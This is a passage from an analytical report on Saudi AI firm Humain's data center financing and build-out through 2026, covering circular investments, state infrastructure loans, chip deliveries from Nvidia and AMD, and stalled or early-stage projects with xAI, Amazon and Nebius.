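Deals of this kind make demand hard to judge because some of the customer's money comes from the seller. Suppose Humain invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on computing power from Humain's data centers. Humain can report $100 million in revenue, and an outsider who sees only that figure might conclude that there is market demand for Saudi capacity. But Humain has only got its own cash back. It has exchanged computing power for shares, and whether that was a good trade depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

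AMD part-owns the joint venture, supplies its chips, and has now invested in its first customer, Luma. If Luma fails, AMD could lose money on both shareholdings, but Humain is more exposed because it leads the venture and will own the buildings.

These investments still make reasonable business sense. A new data center company has trouble borrowing without customers, and Humain can gain one by investing in a young AI company that would otherwise struggle to pay for computing. If Luma becomes valuable, Humain profits from its shares as well as from selling it computing. Other investors also backed Luma, so Humain was not alone in thinking the company worth funding.

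Humain plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. Amin said it would invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom. Hancock quoted him as saying, "We don't do passive investments." According to an article in Phenomenal World (2026), Gulf sovereign funds put a great deal of money into Silicon Valley after the 2008 financial crisis, but their home economies gained little technology or productive capacity from it. That history helps explain Amin's conditions, which are an attempt to get more than a financial return.

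The same conditions will make Humain's future customer list less informative, because a company may rent Saudi capacity to meet an investor's requirement rather than because the capacity is cheap or good. Renewals would be better evidence of price and quality, as would large contracts with companies that have taken no money from Humain.

### The infrastructure fund's loans

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Humain and the Saudi state's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) announced a framework agreement for Infra to lend up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW of data centers. Infra (2026) described the terms as non-binding, so none of the 250 MW was financed at that stage.

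Part of the funding became firmer on 9 November 2026, when Infra and Humain announced two financing agreements worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) in total, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). They were the first transactions under Infra's program for financing AI data centers. A Saudi Press Agency photograph in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) shows the governor of PIF and Infra's chairman, who is also the Saudi economy minister, at the signing.

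Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the size of each loan. One loan, of up to $293 million, is for GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of future capacity. Nexithon is a small website, but Arab News confirms the total and both purposes. Neither party has disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn.

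At the October power rates, 25 MW would power about 7,500 to 10,700 chips, well within the export approval. The loan would provide between $27,000 and $39,000 per chip, close to the roughly $29,000 implied by the press valuation of a GB300. If Huang's rate applies, however, 25 MW would bring Nvidia about $750 million, and the loan would fall far short of the full cost of the systems. Humain would then need other funding for the rest, perhaps from Aramco's cash.

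The January framework also looks too small for its stated purpose. It offered less than $5 million per megawatt, while the GPU loan provides almost $12 million. At the higher rate, $1.2 billion would equip only about 100 of the 250 MW. The two parties may always have expected other lenders to pay for most of the equipment.

Infra's published criteria require a project to have customers for at least half of its capacity by the time the financing closes, but customers in "advanced negotiation" count as well as those with contracts, according to Nexithon Technologies. A startup that Humain had funded would presumably count too. This makes the criteria a weaker test of demand, and the lender is a state fund with its own interest in the success of the kingdom's AI plans. A commercial bank loan against xAI's or Luma's rent would be stronger evidence of demand.

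Paying for the grid early makes sense because substations and transmission lines take years to build, and chips lose value while they sit without power. The risk is that the state ends up with power lines to empty sites, because the data centers would still need financing. Chips for a 1 GW connection would cost about $12 billion at the GPU loan's rate per gigawatt, or $30 billion at Huang's.

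## What had been supplied and built by December 2026

By September 2026, Humain was running AI systems for customers on both Nvidia and AMD chips. It presented the two systems at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh, without giving the power capacity of either. Construction had not begun on most of the much larger data centers announced at the forum, and there was no visible progress at the xAI site.

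### Nvidia

Humain received its first Nvidia chips in December 2025, a few weeks after the export approval. Young's *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* quotes Amin as wanting them "up and running before the start of the new year". Humain did not disclose how many had arrived.

Around 1 September 2026, Humain launched a cloud service that rents out Nvidia's HGX B300 systems. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers, according to Middle East AI News, and uses the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain said customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster.

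Middle East AI News took the 90% figure as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. This is hard to judge without knowing the cluster's size, because a small cluster fills up easily. Humain planned to expand it to about 35 MW by mid-2027, so it must have been smaller than that in September. The only customer named in the report is a ministry of the Saudi state, which controls Humain. The ministry's use is real, but it doesn't show that foreign companies will rent computing power in Saudi Arabia.

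This cluster is probably not the 18,000-chip supercomputer that Humain and Nvidia announced in May 2025. That supercomputer was to use GB300s, which pair Nvidia's GPUs with its Grace processors, whereas the HGX B300 is a board of eight GPUs that goes into more conventional servers. Humain does not appear to have announced that the supercomputer is running.

In October 2026, Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 MW, all of it planned capacity. Its post gave few details. The breakdown below is from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), which EconoTimes summarized.

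| Chips | Power | Approximate number | Target date | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (HGX B300) | 14 MW | 6,000 | Installation from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Not stated |
| Vera Rubin | 50 MW | 15,000* | June 2027 | Unnamed US customer |
| Vera Rubin | 20 MW | 6,000* | July or August 2027 | Humain's cloud service |

*Estimates that divide the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips in proportion to power.

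Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements and deployment plans, so 70 of the 84 MW was not yet firm. Humain did not publish a contract value or financing terms for any part of the expansion, or say whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets.

The expansion probably overlaps with the 35 MW that Humain had mentioned a month earlier. If the 14 MW of Blackwell chips is for Humain's own cloud, that service would gain 34 MW, almost exactly the earlier target. In that case, either the cluster running in September was very small or the 14 MW includes it.

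Even if Humain completes the whole expansion on time, it will be far behind the pace needed for 600,000 chips. The 27,000 chips are 4.5% of that number, and by August 2027 Humain will have used 21 of the 36 months in its plan. To reach 600,000 in the remaining 15 months, it would have to install about 38,000 chips a month, more than in the entire October expansion. Chips that xAI or Amazon installs might count toward the total, but neither company has announced any deliveries for its Saudi project.

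### AMD and Cisco

At the forum, AMD (2025) described a joint venture that would begin operations in 2026, with a first phase of 100 MW of MI450 chips. On 31 August 2026, the three partners announced that a system using an older chip, the MI355X, was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad.

AMD did not give the live system's power in megawatts. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, meaning one that runs trained AI models. Middle East AI News reported Amin as saying that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD chips during 2026. Each MI355X can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, so for 13,000 of them, the chips alone would need about 18 MW. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the rate for the Blackwell part of the October Nvidia plan, the total would be about 30 MW. Both estimates are for the end of the year, not for what was running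 in August, and even the higher one is less than a third of the 100 MW first phase.

The partners plan to deploy up to 250 MW of the joint venture's MI400-series chips, which include the MI450, from 2027, with the first capacity coming online in the second half of that year. If the November announcement meant 100 MW in 2026, as Jones read it, this is a delay of at least six months, though the next phase is now much larger. The partners say they remain on track for up to 1 GW by 2030. Reaching 1 GW would require another 750 MW within about three years of the first 250 MW beginning to open.

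It is also unclear whether the joint venture legally exists yet. In the August release, Cisco still listed the "consummation" of the venture among its forward-looking statements. AMD had listed the venture's formation as a forecast in November 2025, but in August it listed only the expected benefits. The partners may have formed the company and Cisco may have reused old legal text, or the partners may still have been negotiating.

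The ownership of the live system is just as uncertain. The partners called the 250 MW the "next phase" of the joint venture, which suggests that the MI355X system was an earlier phase. But they also described the live system as Humain's, and the 250 MW is the only capacity they said they would deploy "through" the venture. If Humain owns the machines, AMD and Cisco are ordinary suppliers and will lose nothing as shareholders if the machines stand idle.

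The partners attributed the expansion to "strong customer demand" but named no customers. Luma AI, which Amin had presented in November as the user of the first 100 MW, does not appear in the release. At the same fair, AMD and Humain launched AI in a Box, a packaged system for Saudi companies that want to try AI without committing to a large installation. The launch suggests that many of the local businesses they hope to serve are still testing AI.

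### xAI

In the year after the forum, xAI and Humain do not appear to have announced a site, a building contract, the start of construction or a national rollout of Grok. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* had described the first step as a cluster of about 18,000 GB300s to help train future Grok models, but there is no public sign of that cluster. The companies may be working privately, and neither has announced a cancellation, but on the public evidence the project is still a framework agreement.

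SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, dates the xAI takeover to 2 February 2026. SpaceX planned to raise roughly $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each. Musk would keep about 82% of the votes. He therefore largely controls the decision to build in Saudi Arabia, and a shortage of capital seems unlikely to explain the delay.

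*SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reported in November 2026 that SpaceX planned to spend more than $74 billion on a 6 GW campus in Cochise County, Arizona, and a gas-powered one at Starbase, Texas. The Arizona campus alone would be about 12 times the size of the Saudi flagship. These are plans too, and both sites faced public votes on 9 December. Humain offers to spare its customers local hurdles like these votes, but SpaceX's willingness to face them makes it harder to argue that Musk's companies need Saudi land and power.

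Neither Humain nor The National has published the name of the American customer in Humain's October plan. Musk's first phase was also 50 MW, but that is poor evidence that the customer is xAI. Developers often sell capacity in round blocks, and the cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take up to 50 MW at another Humain site.

### Amazon

Apart from its deal with Humain, Amazon has a second data center project in Saudi Arabia. It is a cloud region, a group of data centers through which AWS sells its usual services to customers in the country. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gives its cost as $5.3 billion and its opening date as December 2026. The region will have three availability zones, separate sites that can keep working if one of the others fails. Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) also reported that Amazon's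 cloud project was ready to launch in 2026.

AWS announced that region in March 2024, more than a year before Humain existed, so opening it would not fulfil any part of the November 2025 deal. The two are easy to confuse because AWS and Humain also put their joint investment plan at more than $5 billion. There seems to be no public report of construction, chip deliveries or an opening date for the AI Zone in Riyadh, with its planned 150,000 accelerators.

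### Buildings under construction

Humain had expected to open its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Both were still under construction in March 2026 with the same target date, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026). The Nvidia and AMD systems that Humain presented at LEAP may be in these buildings. Humain has not published how much of the planned 200 MW is in use, but the estimates for the chips suggest that it is a small part.

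MEA Tech Watch also reported that Humain had started installing Qualcomm systems with 1,024 AI100 inference accelerators. These systems belong to a separate partnership, not to any of the November deals. The 211 plots of land are for Humain's long-term goal of 6 GW. Amin said spreading sites across the country would give Humain several fiber-optic routes. A plot is only useful for a data center once it has a power connection.

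Two building contracts are better evidence of committed spending. AI in Arabia (2026) reported that MIS, a Saudi IT contractor, would design and build a data center for Humain for $501 million, after winning a similar project in December 2025. The work was to take 12 months from a signing due on 15 February 2026. That would put completion in early 2027, although AI in Arabia gives the completion date as late 2026.

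In mid-October, Humain was also inviting bids to build another site in Riyadh, called Al-Saad, which was still at an earlier stage than the MIS projects. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the engineering, procurement and construction contract at $1 billion for 100 MW, with an option to expand to 200 MW.

The Al-Saad estimate works out to $10 million per megawatt, apparently before the cost of AI chips. At that price, the $501 million MIS contract would pay for about 50 MW, and the buildings for Humain's target of 1.9 GW by 2030 would cost about $19 billion. In September 2026, Humain was trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new data centers, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cited. Without borrowing, the fund would pay for roughly 250 MW of buildings, excluding chips.

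### The Oxagon campus and Nebius

Humain's most advanced large project outside Riyadh and Dammam was at Oxagon, the industrial city in Neom, a vast state development on the Red Sea coast. It was not part of the forum deals. On 31 August 2026, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt announced the start of construction there. A w.media article, *DataVolt and HUMAIN break ground on first AI data center in NEOM* (2026), reported that the two companies would develop 100 MW of a 360 MW data center. DataVolt plans 1.5 GW for the whole campus, but its announced partnership with Humain covers only the first 100 MW.

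MEED expected the first 100 MW to open in 2028, while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gave a phased opening from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both can be right if some halls open in late 2027 and the rest of the 100 MW follows in 2028.

In October, Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at the site. Arab News called Nebius the campus's first customer, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described the agreement as a framework under which Nebius would become an anchor customer and take half of the first 100 MW.

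The agreement is still encouraging for Humain. Nebius sells computing power, so it can compare Saudi prices with those elsewhere, and it has no reported investment from Humain that would give it another reason to sign. But Nebius would need to find customers for the 50 MW.

### Overlapping figures and the war

The new figures overlap much as those from November 2025 did. Humain often announces a data center's building, power supply, chips and customers separately, so the same 50 MW could appear in a construction contract, a chip plan and a customer agreement. The Nvidia expansion, for example, will need buildings, and Humain has not said whether MIS is constructing them. The GPU loan for 25 MW that Nexithon Technologies described could pay for part of the Nvidia expansion or for other chips.

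The next phase of the AMD and Cisco venture has an upper limit of 250 MW, as did the January 2026 financing framework with Infra. The two figures could refer to some of the same data centers, to entirely different ones, or to capacity for which Humain had not yet chosen a site. None of the companies has said which, so adding the figures to get 500 MW could count some capacity twice.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran added a risk that the forum announcements had not mentioned. Hancock reported that Humain told Bloomberg in September that its timeline remained on track despite the war. Humain had an interest in reassuring investors, however, and a 2030 target can stay "on track" even if earlier dates slip. No specific delay, damage or canceled contract at these projects appears to have been publicly linked to the fighting. The partners gave no reason for moving the AMD chips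 to later dates, so the change is not evidence that the war affected the projects.
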